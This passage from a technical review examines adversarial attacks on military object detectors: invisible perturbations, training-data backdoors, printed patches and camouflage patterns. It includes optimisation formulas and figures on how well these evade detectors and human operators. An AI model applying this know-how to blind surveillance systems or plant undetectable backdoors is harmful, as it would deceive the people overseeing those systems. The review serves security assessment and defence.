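The patterns did not transfer well between cameras. The one made for daytime infrared reduced mAP by 39% on the night-time infrared videos and 29% on the visible-light videos, while the one made for visible light reduced it by only 7% and 2% on the two infrared sets. Each set of videos had its own detector, so the poor transfer was probably due to different weights as well as different images. An attacker would need to know which camera supplies the model, and perhaps have footage from it.

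### Why the operator must not notice

An operator often watches the same video that the detector processes. If they see a strange texture over the picture, they can ignore the software, search the scene themselves and report a fault. The attack therefore hides a tank for long only if the picture still looks normal.

Van Lier and colleagues chose 8 steps because the pattern became easier to see from 9 upwards. They judged this by eye, without testing operators, and accept that a trained operator might notice a weaker pattern. The attack could also be detected because the pattern adds fine detail that the camera's optics would not normally produce, which makes losslessly compressed files larger and shows up in spatial-frequency analysis. Lossy compression, which many video links use, might remove part of the pattern, but the study did not test that.

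The missing boxes could also be a clue to the attack. It hides every object, so a busy street without a single box would look wrong if the detector normally marks passing cars and people. The paper suggests hiding only chosen types of object as a next step for research.

### A person labelled "teddy bear"

An attacker who poisons a model's training data does not have to alter the video once the model is in service. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a US research centre that does much of its work for the armed forces, described an example in STO-MP-IST-190-28, a paper for the IST-190 symposium of NATO's information systems panel. The researchers trained a model to have a backdoor, a hidden response to a bull's-eye pattern. When the pattern appeared with a person, the model labelled the person "teddy bear". It still labelled people without the pattern correctly, and the pattern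 had no effect on other objects.

In an August 2020 press release, Johns Hopkins APL said that one of its researchers had trained the backdoor into a copy of a popular network within hours. Mike Wolmetz, who managed the laboratory's research on human and machine intelligence, described such weaknesses as "easy to insert" and "often impossible to detect". The NATO paper supports the second claim, reporting that the best method for detecting backdoors was just over 20% accurate.

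That figure comes from a different experiment, on handwritten digits. For *The TrojAI Software Framework*, Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley (2020) trained 2,160 small classifiers at APL with US intelligence funding, so the study is allied national work. They added a small mark to some pictures of the digit 4 and labelled those pictures 5. They varied the mark, its position and rotation, the share of poisoned data and a training setting, then scanned the models with Neural Cleanse, a published method that uses a kind of gradient attack for defence. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to any image. If one label needs an unusually small pattern, the model probably has a backdoor.

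Neural Cleanse flagged about 18% of the poisoned models. It flagged 20.59% of those poisoned with a mark shaped like a backwards lambda and 13.16% of those poisoned with a random block of pixels. All the models had been poisoned, so the test did not measure false alarms on clean models. One likely reason for the low detection rate is that the mark affected only the digit 4, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for a pattern that works on every kind of image. The bull's-eye affected only people, so Neural Cleanse might have missed it too, but the digit experiment did not test that.

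Detection has improved a lot since then. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on backdoors called TrojAI, with APL among its testers. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives results for hidden collections of clean and poisoned models. In two rounds on object detectors, in 2022 and 2023, a team led from Purdue University scored 0.96 and 0.93. The score is the chance that a detection method rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5. These scores can't be compared directly with the 20%, but they show that "often impossible to detect" no longer holds for the kinds of trigger tested.

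Like Neural Cleanse, Purdue's method reconstructs the trigger, an approach that works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. Scanners also raise false alarms on some clean models, which have learned accidental shortcuts that behave like backdoors. Many scanners became tuned to the models in a particular round and lost accuracy when training settings changed. Reese and colleagues describe complete removal as an unsolved problem. The available methods weaken a backdoor, but nobody can be sure it is gone, so an armed force that finds one may have to discard the model.

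### Poisoning a detector of military vehicles

The closest test on military targets gave weaker results than APL's example. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 public images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks for *AutoDetect*, another allied national study from TNO. They put a small, partly transparent square in the corner of some training images and labelled the objects in those images as trucks. They then added the square to every test image and counted how many the detector misclassified as containing trucks.

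With 30% of the training images poisoned, YOLOv3 gave the attackers' chosen wrong answer in at most 28.9% of attempts. Poisoning 40% raised the maximum to 52.2%, but the detector's score on clean images (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 94.2% to 71.5%. A buyer would probably notice that drop in acceptance tests. With 20% poisoned, the newer YOLOv10 gave the attackers' chosen answer in no more than 10% of attempts.

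Even 52% may be too high an estimate of the square's effect. The detectors often mistook objects for trucks at least as frequently in clean images as in images with the square. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from training on wrong labels, from which the detectors learned to sometimes classify tanks and cars as trucks. To isolate the square's effect, a tester would have to subtract the error rate on clean images.

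The team also built software to find poisoned images before training. It compresses and then rebuilds each image. Ordinary scenery is rebuilt well and unusual patterns badly, so a small area with a large error suggests an added square. On the military images, this separated clean from poisoned ones with a score of 0.94 on the same scale as the TrojAI results. On civilian images with squares 10 pixels wide, it performed no better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small squares can poison a model enough to matter. Yet 10 pixels was the most successful size against YOLOv10 at 30% poisoning, with a success rate of 39.4%, although wrong labels may explain much of that result too.

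### Could an opponent use these attacks?

Elie Alhajjar of the US Military Academy argued in the 2022 essay for the JAPCC that the threat is pressing. The essay is NATO work, but it draws its examples from civilian research and contains no new experiments. Few people have a reason in everyday life to calculate a pattern that fools a camera, but an enemy in wartime has the motive, time and skill to do it. Armed forces particularly want autonomous systems for enemy-held ground, where soldiers are at most risk and the enemy has most control over what the sensors see. Because attacks can transfer between models, the enemy may not need a copy of the one it is attacking. Alhajjar adds that people find it hard to predict when an attack will work or how the system will then behave, so a commander can't rely on intuition to spot dangerous situations. Armed forces should therefore know how robust a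 system is before they use it for critical missions.

In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND examined what an attacker would have to know and control, using the case of an enemy trying to hide a valuable object from US surveillance. The study is national work from a NATO member.

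The researchers used the fast gradient sign method to test how much an attacker's knowledge of a classifier matters. Their classifier, tested on a civilian set of small pictures of cars, dogs, ships and other subjects, labelled 73% of clean pictures correctly. An attacker with an exact copy of it reduced that to 8%, below the 10% expected from guessing among the ten labels. Attackers without a copy built their own models and relied on transfer, meaning that pictures altered to fool those models would also fool the original. Accuracy fell to 10% when these attackers knew both the training data and the network's design but not its weights, to 15% when they knew only the design, to 16% when they knew only the data, and to 18% when they knew neither.

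On this evidence, secrecy protects a model very little, which supports Alhajjar. However, the pictures in the set are very similar, and Zhang and colleagues suggest this may have made the attacker's model unusually close to the real one. TNO's patterns lost most of their effect when the camera changed, so the transfer between RAND's models is probably a poor guide to military sensors. RAND does not state how much each pixel's value could change, so its limit can't be compared with TNO's 8 steps.

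RAND considers the threat limited, partly because an enemy can seldom alter the pixels inside someone else's system. The enemy has to change the object instead, and doesn't choose the height or angle from which a drone films it. RAND researchers put printed adversarial patches on a Jeep and filmed it from up to 400 feet. The patches worked almost perfectly in digital tests, but stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve them. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a patch for realistic surveillance distances might have to be as big as a football field. Even an attack that succeeds on 99% of frames would leave the vehicle visible once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second, often enough for software to track it. Once the defenders discover a pattern, they can train the model to recognise it. Ordinary camouflage is also often cheaper and more effective.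 The team failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the papers presented only their best examples.

These are good reasons to doubt that patterns on vehicles are an urgent danger, but parts of the argument are weaker. The figure of 3.3 seconds assumes that errors in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a detector that misses a tank in one will often miss it in the next. Retraining also depends on someone noticing the attack. In RAND's scenario, people check only what the software reports, because there is too much footage to watch, so nobody would look at the frames from which the tank had vanished. That is also a problem for the JAPCC essay, which recommends keeping people involved so that they can recognise an attack. (It also recommends adversarial training.)

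RAND excluded attacks that alter pixels inside the system from its assessment because they require a cyberattack, so its conclusion does not cover TNO's experiment. Van Lier and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get the model from an insider and reach the camera or its video stream during maintenance or a software update. They consider success unlikely but the consequences severe. A year later, Liezenga and colleagues, also at TNO, were more doubtful and called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker can add invisible noise to military images.

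Zhang and colleagues point out that an intruder with that access could do something more destructive. But operators would notice a dead video feed within seconds, whereas an invisible pattern could hide a convoy's movement for hours and leave the intruder's access intact.

Poisoning a public dataset or a pretrained model needs no such access, and RAND did not examine it. Reese and colleagues consider the supply chain a major weakness, since no single organisation can check all the outside data and models it uses. The TNO results suggest that an attacker who can only tamper with part of a dataset would have to spoil so much of it that the buyer might notice. But someone who supplies a finished model controls all the training data, and can keep adjusting the model until the trigger works and the ordinary test scores look normal.

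## Printed patches and the limits of viewing angle and distance

A tank crew needs no access to the opponent's software to fix a printed pattern to its own turret. But unlike an attacker who alters pixels directly, the crew does not control the model's exact input and has to guess what it will be.

The limits on the pattern also differ. Let $q$ be the patch and $m$ a mask that equals 1 where the patch covers the image $x$ and 0 elsewhere. The model then receives

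$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot q,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A patch 50 pixels square covers about 5% of an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker can give those 2,500 pixels any colour but can't touch the other 47,676. TNO's universal perturbation could change every pixel in the frame, but only by 8 brightness steps. A print that faint would achieve little outdoors, where a passing cloud changes the brightness by more than that.

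Strong colours survive changes of light better, but printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show, and fine detail blurs. Attackers therefore usually add terms to the training objective that favour patterns a printer and camera can handle, as Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. Australian universities did that work with US Air Force funding, outside the NATO-sponsored research. One common term, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises patterns with many abrupt changes.

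### Training one pattern for many views

If an attacker trains a patch on a single photograph, it may stop working as soon as the camera moves. Expectation over transformation avoids this by training the patch on many simulated views and choosing the pattern that does best on average:

$$q^*=\arg\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,T}\left[P_f\big(t\mid A_T(q,x)\big)\right].$$

$T$ is a randomly chosen change of view, such as a rotation or a new distance, and $A_T(q,x)$ is the image $x$ with the patch pasted in as a camera would see it after that change. $P_f(t\mid\cdot)$ is the probability the model gives to $t$, the wrong label the attacker wants. The software draws a batch of images and a random view for each, warps the patch to match and pastes it in. It calculates how each colour in the patch affects the average probability of $t$, adjusts the colours and repeats the process with new images and views.

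Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.98 from straight ahead, 0.10 from 30° to the side and 0.05 from 50°, while a second gives 0.70, 0.65 and 0.55 from the same angles. The averages are 0.38 and 0.63, so the method keeps the second pattern, although it is weaker from straight ahead.

Optimizing for average success can also produce a patch that never works from difficult views. A pattern that always works from 90% of directions and never from the rest has a higher average than one that works 85% of the time from every direction. The tank crew might prefer the second, because a drone pilot who discovers where the first fails can approach from there. The method also prepares the patch only for changes that someone has simulated, so the patch may fail when muddy if nobody simulated mud.

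### APL's two experiments

The NATO paper in which Johns Hopkins APL described its "teddy bear" backdoor, STO-MP-IST-190-28, also reports two experiments with patches. The first used semi-transparent patches, which have a mask value between 0 and 1 in the formula for $x'$. At 0.5, a patch can change a pixel by at most half the brightness scale, so it is less conspicuous than an opaque patch but also less able to mislead the model.

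Patches trained on more rotations worked over a wider range of angles but succeeded less often overall. Patch size mattered more than any other factor, which is a problem for an attacker who wants to avoid notice, since bigger patches are easier for people to see.

The second experiment concerned yaw, the sideways angle that grows as a drone flies round a tank and sees a patch on its side more obliquely. According to the NATO paper, the researchers trained these patches on video, and the patches lost all effect at about ±60°. In the study behind the result, *Patch Attack Invariance* by Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021), however, the researchers inserted simulated patches into still photographs, and success fell steeply near 60° and reached zero by ±70° in almost every case. APL published this fuller account outside NATO, so it is allied national work.

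Lennon and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, a widely used civilian classifier, with full knowledge of its weights. They chose 15 wrong labels, such as "mailbox", and trained patches to produce each one, using 200 batches of 32 photographs. They pasted each patch into 320 other photographs at every angle or distance tested and measured how often the classifier gave the intended label. The table gives this success rate, averaged over the test range, for the labels that were easiest, intermediate and hardest to produce.

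| Change of view | Views used in training | Easiest five labels | Middle five | Hardest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | Head-on only | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| Yaw | Up to ±60° | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Rotation in the patch's own plane | Upright only | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Rotation in the patch's own plane | All angles | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Distance | 7 units | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Distance | 4 to 10 units | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.20 |

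The yaw tests covered 180°, so a patch that always worked within ±60° and never beyond would have scored 0.67. The best group scored 0.52. The choice of label made more difference than any amount of training, since patches for the five hardest labels almost never succeeded from any angle.

Wider training raised most of these averages, whereas the semi-transparent patches had become less successful overall. The two results are closer than they look, because the middle group's patches also became less successful at their best angle. When trained only upright, they succeeded almost every time at that angle and failed when turned. After training on all rotations, they succeeded 40% to 80% of the time at every angle, which raised their average. Semi-transparent patches may have suffered more because they had less contrast, though neither experiment isolates that cause.

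### How far geometry limits a patch

APL's researchers argue that a fixed, flat patch has a limit that better training can't remove. Seen from an angle $\psi$ to one side (yaw), a patch of width $w$ appears only $w\cos\psi$ wide, which is half its width at 60° and about a third at 70°. Rotation in the patch's own plane keeps all the pattern's detail, so an attacker can train for it, and doing so raised the best group's score tenfold. Yaw squeezes the detail into fewer pixels, and training for it raised the score by only about half. When Lennon and colleagues combined the two kinds of rotation, each had about the same effect as it did alone, which supports a separate limit for yaw.

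The evidence is good for a single patch that has to work from both the front and the side. But every training range was centred on the head-on view, and the method optimised average performance, so it was unlikely to trade performance at easy angles for performance at steep ones. An attacker could stretch a patch to three times its normal width so that it looks roughly normal from 70° to the side, much as road painters stretch the letters of "SLOW" so that drivers can read them at a shallow angle. The stretched patch would need three times the space and might fail from the front, but an attacker who expects drones to come along one road could accept that.

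A crew can also put patches on all four sides and the roof of a box-shaped vehicle, so that any camera above the ground sees at least one of them from within about 55° of head-on. The worst position is on the diagonal line out through a top corner, where the camera sees two sides and the roof at the same angle. That angle is just inside APL's limit, but a patch seen from it loses over 40% of its apparent width. *ACTIVE* (2023), a South Korean study by Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, uses a pattern over the vehicle's whole surface, designed to mislead detectors from any viewpoint.

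A changing pattern could also help. In *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?*, Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues (2023) studied attacks that account for the observer's position along its whole path. A screen on the side of a tank could show a pattern stretched for the drone's current angle. The screen would still look narrow from 70°, and the crew would need to know where the drone was, which they often don't. This study, too, is allied national work from APL.

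In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), an Australian study from outside NATO, Du, Chen and colleagues put printed patches on and near cars and significantly reduced a detector's ability to find the cars from the air. This does not refute the argument about viewing angle, because a camera above a car sees the roof almost head-on, the angle at which APL's patches also worked best. A drone approaching low over a field has a much worse view of the same roof.

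APL's figure of 60° to 70° may be too low for a tank, because the patches had to produce one particular wrong label, and a patch that only needs to make a detector miss the vehicle might tolerate steeper angles. It may also be too high, because the attackers had the classifier's weights and never printed the patches. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a civilian benchmark of patches on road signs from an American university and Microsoft, warns that digital tests can mislead if they ignore pose, position and lighting. APL's test covered pose and position, but Lennon and colleagues left lighting and colour for later work, so the test probably overstates how well the patches would work.

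### The Belgian test of vision transformers

The Royal Military Academy's *AI – Resistant Camouflage* uses a photograph of the Belgian armed forces presenting their new camouflage clothing in April 2022 to explain a project of the same name. A YOLOv5 detector detected the soldiers in the photograph about as confidently as the defence minister. The project runs from 2023 to 2027 with €0.4 million from a Belgian defence research fund, and its researchers plan to test prints outdoors in varying light.

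The project's first published attack on recognition models was digital. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) tested patches against four vision transformers, which compare small squares of an image with one another. They retrained each model on 20,000 pictures to detect whether a person was present, then trained patches to lower its probability of "person". The simulated views included rotations up to 20°, sizes from 25% to 125% of the original, slanted perspectives, and changes in brightness and contrast. They also simulated creases, since soldiers would wear such a patch on cloth. Extra terms in the training kept the patch smooth and close to an ordinary picture.

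In this study, the attack success rate is the share of all pictures of people in which the model missed the person:

| Model and earlier training | People found without a patch | People missed with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, on the ImageNet-1k picture set | 99.70% | 66.40% |
| ViT, on the larger ImageNet-21k set | 99.70% | 40.04% |
| DINO, without labels | 99.17% | 99.97% |
| DINOv3, a later version of DINO | 68.58% | 65.17% |

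The denominator includes people whom the model would have missed anyway. That hardly matters for the first three models, but DINOv3 missed about 31% of people without a patch. Subtracting those misses leaves about 34 percentage points for the patch, which would make DINOv3 the most resistant of the four models instead of the second most. The adjusted figure is uncertain, because the study gives DINOv3's accuracy on clean pictures as 81.0% in one table and 94.2% in another.

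Cools and colleagues suggest that training on a larger image set made the second ViT more resistant than the first. That's plausible, but they trained the patch against the first model for about 4,000 steps and the patch against the second for about 3,000. The extra training or chance could explain some of the gap, since they used a single random starting point.

The patches were also large. They started at 128 by 128 pixels, about a third of the area of the model's input, and the researchers resized them to between 30% and 60% of the picture's size for the tests. The pictures were close crops around people, so a randomly placed patch must often have hidden much of the person. The study didn't compare the patches with a plain grey square or random noise of the same size, a comparison that Cools and colleagues list as future work. The Belgian results therefore can't show how much of the effect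 came from the pattern and how much from covering part of the picture. TNO's masking experiment suggests that a plain cover would have an effect well below 99.97%, but it used different models and photographs of vehicles.

According to the abstract, the results confirm that patches transfer from older convolutional networks to transformers, but they show this only for the technique, which came from research on convolutional detectors. The researchers trained a patch for each transformer with access to that model, so the success rates measure white-box attacks. The only sign that a finished patch transfers between models is one example picture, in which a patch made for the second ViT cut the first ViT's probability of "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%.

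The Belgian project lists this study among its publications, so it is allied national work, but it is linked to NATO through one author, Kasper Cools. *NATO STO RTG SCI-359*, an entry in the Royal Military Academy's research register, lists him as a member, from October 2023 to October 2026, of a NATO task group on camouflage and deception against artificial intelligence. Neither the entry nor the study describes the experiment as the group's work, but it may have informed the group's discussions, particularly as the co-authors came from Belgian, Dutch and German institutions.

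### Patch size and position

One of those co-authors, Claudia Hübner of the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, also co-wrote *Generating Adversarial Patches for Physical Camouflage* (Hübner and Schwegmann, 2025), a review that compares three ways to make patches for military equipment. Gradient methods use the model's internals, as in the formula for expectation over transformation. Evolutionary algorithms create many patterns, keep the ones that work best, combine or alter them and repeat. An attacker needs only the model's outputs to do this. Generative networks learn to produce realistic-looking patterns, some of which can evade several models. All three methods still have to cope with physical constraints, a changing environment and the need to adapt quickly. The review is national work from an allied country. It contains no new test, and its published record mentions no NATO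 group.

The next paper in the same SPIE volume is "Adversarial patch size and positioning". The volume's listed sponsors are SPIE and two photonics companies, which gives no indication that a NATO task group was involved in either paper.

The effects of a patch's size and position are hard to isolate because both change how much of the tank the patch hides. Moving a patch from the grass onto the hull brings it closer to the features that the model uses, but also hides some of them. Enlarging it gives the attacker more pixels, but also hides more of the tank. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), a civilian benchmark, addresses the problem of position by testing ten existing patches at positions across whole images. Earlier benchmarks offered little evidence for or against the natural expectation that a patch does more harm on the object than on the background.

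Results from digital tests may not hold for printed patches. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) tested two kinds of patch on a YOLO detector in the physical world, one meant to work anywhere in the scene and one that partly overlaps its target. The patches' effect depended notably on size, position, rotation, brightness and hue. The study comes from Austria, which is not a NATO member. In a 2026 civilian trial of printed patches seen from the air, the best place for the patch also differed between digital tests and real prints.

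### Five pixels at two kilometres

Distance is probably a harder limit than angle. If each pixel of a camera covers an angle $\alpha$, measured in radians, a patch of width $w$ at range $R$ and yaw $\psi$ is about

$$n=\frac{w\cos\psi}{\alpha R}$$

pixels wide. At 0.1 milliradian per pixel and a range of 2 km, each pixel covers 20 cm, so a one-metre patch seen head-on is only five pixels across. From 60° to the side it is two and a half pixels across.

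The Belgian patches were originally 128 pixels wide. To show that much detail at 2 km, a print would have to be nearly 26 metres wide, several times the length of a tank. A one-metre print would show it only within about 80 metres. RAND's patches on a Jeep stopped working above about 100 feet for the same reason. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) is also allied national work, with RAND authors. It reports tests of printed patches against detectors that view vehicles from above, where the target's apparent size varies a great deal.

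An attacker could design a patch to be seen at five pixels wide, using a few large squares of colour instead of fine detail. But the squares won't line up with the camera's pixels, and a pixel that straddles two squares records a mixture of their colours. A square must be two pixels wide, or 40 cm at this range, for at least one pixel in each direction to fall wholly inside it. A one-metre patch has room for two such squares in each direction, so the attacker has only four colours to choose. That is very little to mislead a model with, although no public NATO test has tried such a patch. Bagley and colleagues also build patches from clusters of pixels to make them more robust outdoors.

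At this distance, a hull seven metres long still covers 35 pixels from the side, which may be enough for a detector trained on distant vehicles. The software can therefore find the tank at some distances where the camera can't resolve the patch. A sharper camera lets the software find the tank from farther away, but it also resolves the patch from farther away. As a drone closes from 2 km to 200 metres, the patch grows from 5 pixels to 50 and its pattern may begin to work, but by then the software has had 1,800 metres of approach in which to find the tank.

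## Camouflage designed to mislead machines

Adversarial camouflage covers much of an object's surface, so on the side of a tank 2 km away it can fill most of the hull's 35 pixels, while a patch fills five. However, seven metres of hull painted to mislead a computer may be obvious to anyone with binoculars.

### Hiding from people, hiding from a model, and getting the wrong name

Ordinary camouflage hides an object from people by matching its background and breaking up its outline. A pattern designed to mislead a model is meant either to keep a detector from finding the object or to make a classifier mislabel it, for example by labeling a frigate as a cruise ship.

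A pattern that achieves one of these aims can undermine another. The new Belgian uniforms were meant to hide soldiers from people but did not hide them from YOLOv5. Patches often have the opposite problem. *Developing Imperceptible Adversarial Patches to Camouflage Military Assets From Computer Vision Enabled Technologies* (2022), an Australian study from outside NATO, describes earlier aircraft patches as so conspicuous to people that armed forces would be unlikely to use them. Some extended beyond the aircraft, so nobody could have printed them and stuck them on. Conspicuous patches make more sense for objects that are hard to hide from people anyway. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* gives this as its motive, since camouflage nets can't easily conceal large assets such as planes and ships.

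Camouflage that hides an object from one model can also expose it to another. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (Van Etten, 2022) raises this objection. The paper comes from IQT Labs, an American research group, so it is allied national work. A related IQT post, *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, describes how researchers pasted ten published patches onto 1,667 pieces of satellite imagery, at random sizes and positions, and trained a detector to look for the patches instead of the aircraft. The detector found them easily. An opponent who runs both detectors would therefore learn that something in the field is worth hiding.

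If a person checks the results, camouflage that causes software to mislabel a tank protects it less than camouflage that prevents detection. A tank labelled "truck" still appears on the operator's screen, and the operator can see that it is a tank. The wrong label protects the tank only if the software acts on it without human review, or if so many trucks appear that nobody looks at each one.

### A frigate labelled as a civilian ship

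The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI) tried to make a classifier mistake warships for civilian ships. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) trained one network to tell military from civilian ships, then used it to train a second network, a generator, to produce patterns that cover parts of a ship. In each training cycle, the software blends a pattern into photographs of frigates, the classifier calculates the probability that each ship is military, and the generator's weights change to lower that probability. Aurdal and colleagues found the finished patterns very effective against the classifier used in training. FFI published this study and two follow-ups through SPIE, so all three are allied national work.

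In the first follow-up, *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (April 2020), Løkken, Brattli and colleagues degraded the patterns and found that the worse the damage, the harder it was to fool the classifier. The patterns withstood added noise and clutter better than a loss of contrast or resolution. This may be because random noise partly cancels out over a large pattern, whereas low contrast weakens the whole pattern and low resolution merges neighbouring stripes. This weakness matters for a frigate because haze and distance reduce both contrast and resolution. The team also trained new generators on degraded patterns, much as patch designers train on simulated views, and initial results suggested that this made the camouflage more robust.

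*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, September 2020) tested whether adversarial camouflage transfers to other classifiers. The researchers used greyscale versions of photographs from a website for ship enthusiasts. They trained three classifiers to separate military from civilian ships on 93,000 images, and four to separate frigates from cruise ships on 3,600. All were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks, with between 18 and 101 layers. Each had to make no more than three errors on 191 test images.

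On each of 500 frigates, the researchers marked by hand an area where the generator could place its pattern. They blurred the edges and made the pattern 90% opaque to imitate paint. As controls, they filled the same areas of the test images with pieces of cruise ship or with a checkerboard. The classifiers still confidently labelled the frigates as military, so covering part of the ship was not enough to explain the later failures.

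They then tried the generated patterns on six photographs of frigates:

| Classifier used to train the pattern | Classifier tested | Result on six frigates |
|---|---|---|
| Frigate/cruise ship, 18 layers | The same one | Five labelled civilian |
| Frigate/cruise ship, 18 layers | Frigate/cruise ship, 34 layers | One labelled civilian |
| Frigate/cruise ship, 18 layers | Three military/civilian classifiers | None labelled civilian |
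| Military/civilian, 18 layers | Frigate/cruise ship, 18 layers | One labelled civilian |
| Four frigate/cruise ship classifiers together | Each of those four | At least two labelled civilian, at least one still military |

The patterns transferred poorly to other classifiers. The one that fooled its own classifier on five frigates had no effect on the three classifiers trained on a wider range of ships. Unexpectedly, the pattern trained against a military/civilian classifier disturbed the 50-layer frigate/cruise ship network more than the 50-layer network that shared its training data. Løkken and colleagues call the results somewhat inconclusive, and six photographs are too few to support firm conclusions. A pattern that worked on 40% of all frigates would still fail on all six about one time in twenty.

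The pattern trained against four classifiers looks more promising for a navy that doesn't know which software it faces. The researchers say it is meant to make the classifiers less confident rather than fool them completely, and they set a target of less than 25% confidence in "military". But the two probabilities add up to one, so a classifier that meets this target gives "civilian" more than 75% and misclassifies the ship. Every classifier still labelled at least one frigate as military, so the pattern only partly met its target. It may be a useful compromise among known models, but the team tested it only on the four classifiers used in training, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work on others.

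The classifiers did not learn while the generator was training, so they could not adapt to its camouflage. A navy that retrained its classifier on photographs of a painted frigate would be harder to mislead.

### Patterns in military colours

FFI worked in greyscale and let the generator choose any shade. Armies have less choice, because bright colours would make their vehicles easy for people to spot. A team at TNO has designed patterns that use only colours close to those of camouflage netting common among NATO forces. According to the team's summary of this allied national work, each pattern prevents detection, lowers the model's confidence, or makes the model report many false objects with low confidence.

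These outcomes are not equally useful. Lower confidence protects an object only if its score falls below the display's threshold, and weak false detections matter only if their scores exceed it. Even then, a cluster of them in an empty field could attract attention. The summary does not quantify how much limiting the colours reduces effectiveness.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes a German experiment in which researchers fixed the camouflage's colours in advance and used software to determine only the shapes. The paper, from Fraunhofer IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, was presented at a conference that NATO's information systems panel organised in Bath in May 2026 (IST-224).

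The method scatters 256 points over a square, gives each a colour from a military-style palette, and colours every pixel like its nearest point. The result is a mosaic of angular cells that resembles splinter camouflage. Sharp borders would leave the software without a usable gradient, so it blends the colours slightly where cells meet. If $d_i(p)$ is the distance from pixel $p$ to point $i$, and $c_i$ is that point's colour, then the pixel's colour is

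$$F(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{256} w_i(p)\,c_i,\qquad w_i(p)=\frac{e^{-d_i(p)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k(p)/\tau}}.$$

A smaller $\tau$ gives sharper borders. The software moves the points, without changing the colours, to lower a detector's confidence that a person is present. It therefore adjusts 512 numbers, two for each point, compared with 196,608 for an unrestricted colour patch of the same 256 by 256 pixels.

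Pasting such a pattern onto people as an ordinary patch had little effect. The detector's average precision was 0.45 with random mosaics in the same colours and between 0.39 and 0.42 with optimised ones. The researchers describe this as weak compared with a regular adversarial patch, so fixing the colours and shapes does seem to make the patch much less effective. Covering people's clothes with the pattern worked far better. The next table gives the detector's average precision on computer-generated people, first in their original scenes and then in front of other backgrounds.

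| Palette | Original scenes, random pattern | Original scenes, optimised | New backgrounds, random pattern | New backgrounds, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Spring | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| Coastal | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Sahara | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.51 |
| Urban 1 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| Night 1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The random patterns cover the same clothes in the same colours, so the difference comes from where the software put the points.

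The larger area alone does not explain the improvement. Patterns trained as pasted patches lowered precision by only 0.06 to 0.08 when put on clothes, and patterns trained on clothes lowered it by only 0.04 to 0.07 when pasted as patches. The strong results came only from patterns both trained and used on clothes. A uniform designer would probably have to train patterns on garments like the ones soldiers will wear, though the clothing set also contained more images, which may have helped.

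The patterns also worked against other detectors. The team trained them against one version of YOLOv10 and tested them on models from four YOLO generations, where precision fell by 0.37 on average. The drop ranged from 0.18 for YOLOv9e to 0.51 for YOLOv10s. The team calls this a black-box setting, but FFI would have called it grey-box because all the detectors were trained on the same public image collection. FFI's own patterns transferred much less well between classifiers trained on different data. The patterns might therefore have less effect on an enemy detector trained on the enemy's own drone footage.

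A mosaic optimised in forest colours and repainted in desert colours did no better than a random one, so an army would have to repeat the optimisation for each theatre. Lightening just one dark green in a forest pattern raised precision by about 0.17, undoing roughly half of what optimisation had gained with that palette. Sun and dust lighten paint and cloth, so a pattern could lose much of its effect in service.

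The experiments were all digital, and no human observers took part. The researchers write that people can't distinguish an optimised mosaic from an ordinary one. That is plausible, since both have the same colours and kinds of shape, but it doesn't show that the mosaic hides a soldier in a wood, and the researchers don't claim that it does.

### Finding the features a model uses

Designers can also start by identifying the features a model uses to recognise a vehicle. In allied national research at Fraunhofer IOSB, Schwegmann (2022) proposed using explanation methods for this in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition*. The features people notice do not carry over to a model, whose features depend on its training data and are often obscure. A designer who relies on their own eyes may therefore cover the wrong part of the vehicle.

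Schwegmann's two methods, LIME and Grad-CAM, both show which parts of an image affected the answer. LIME divides the picture into regions, hides different combinations of them, and records how the model's output changes. It then fits a simple sum to the results:

$$P(\text{truck})\approx b+\sum_k a_k z_k,$$

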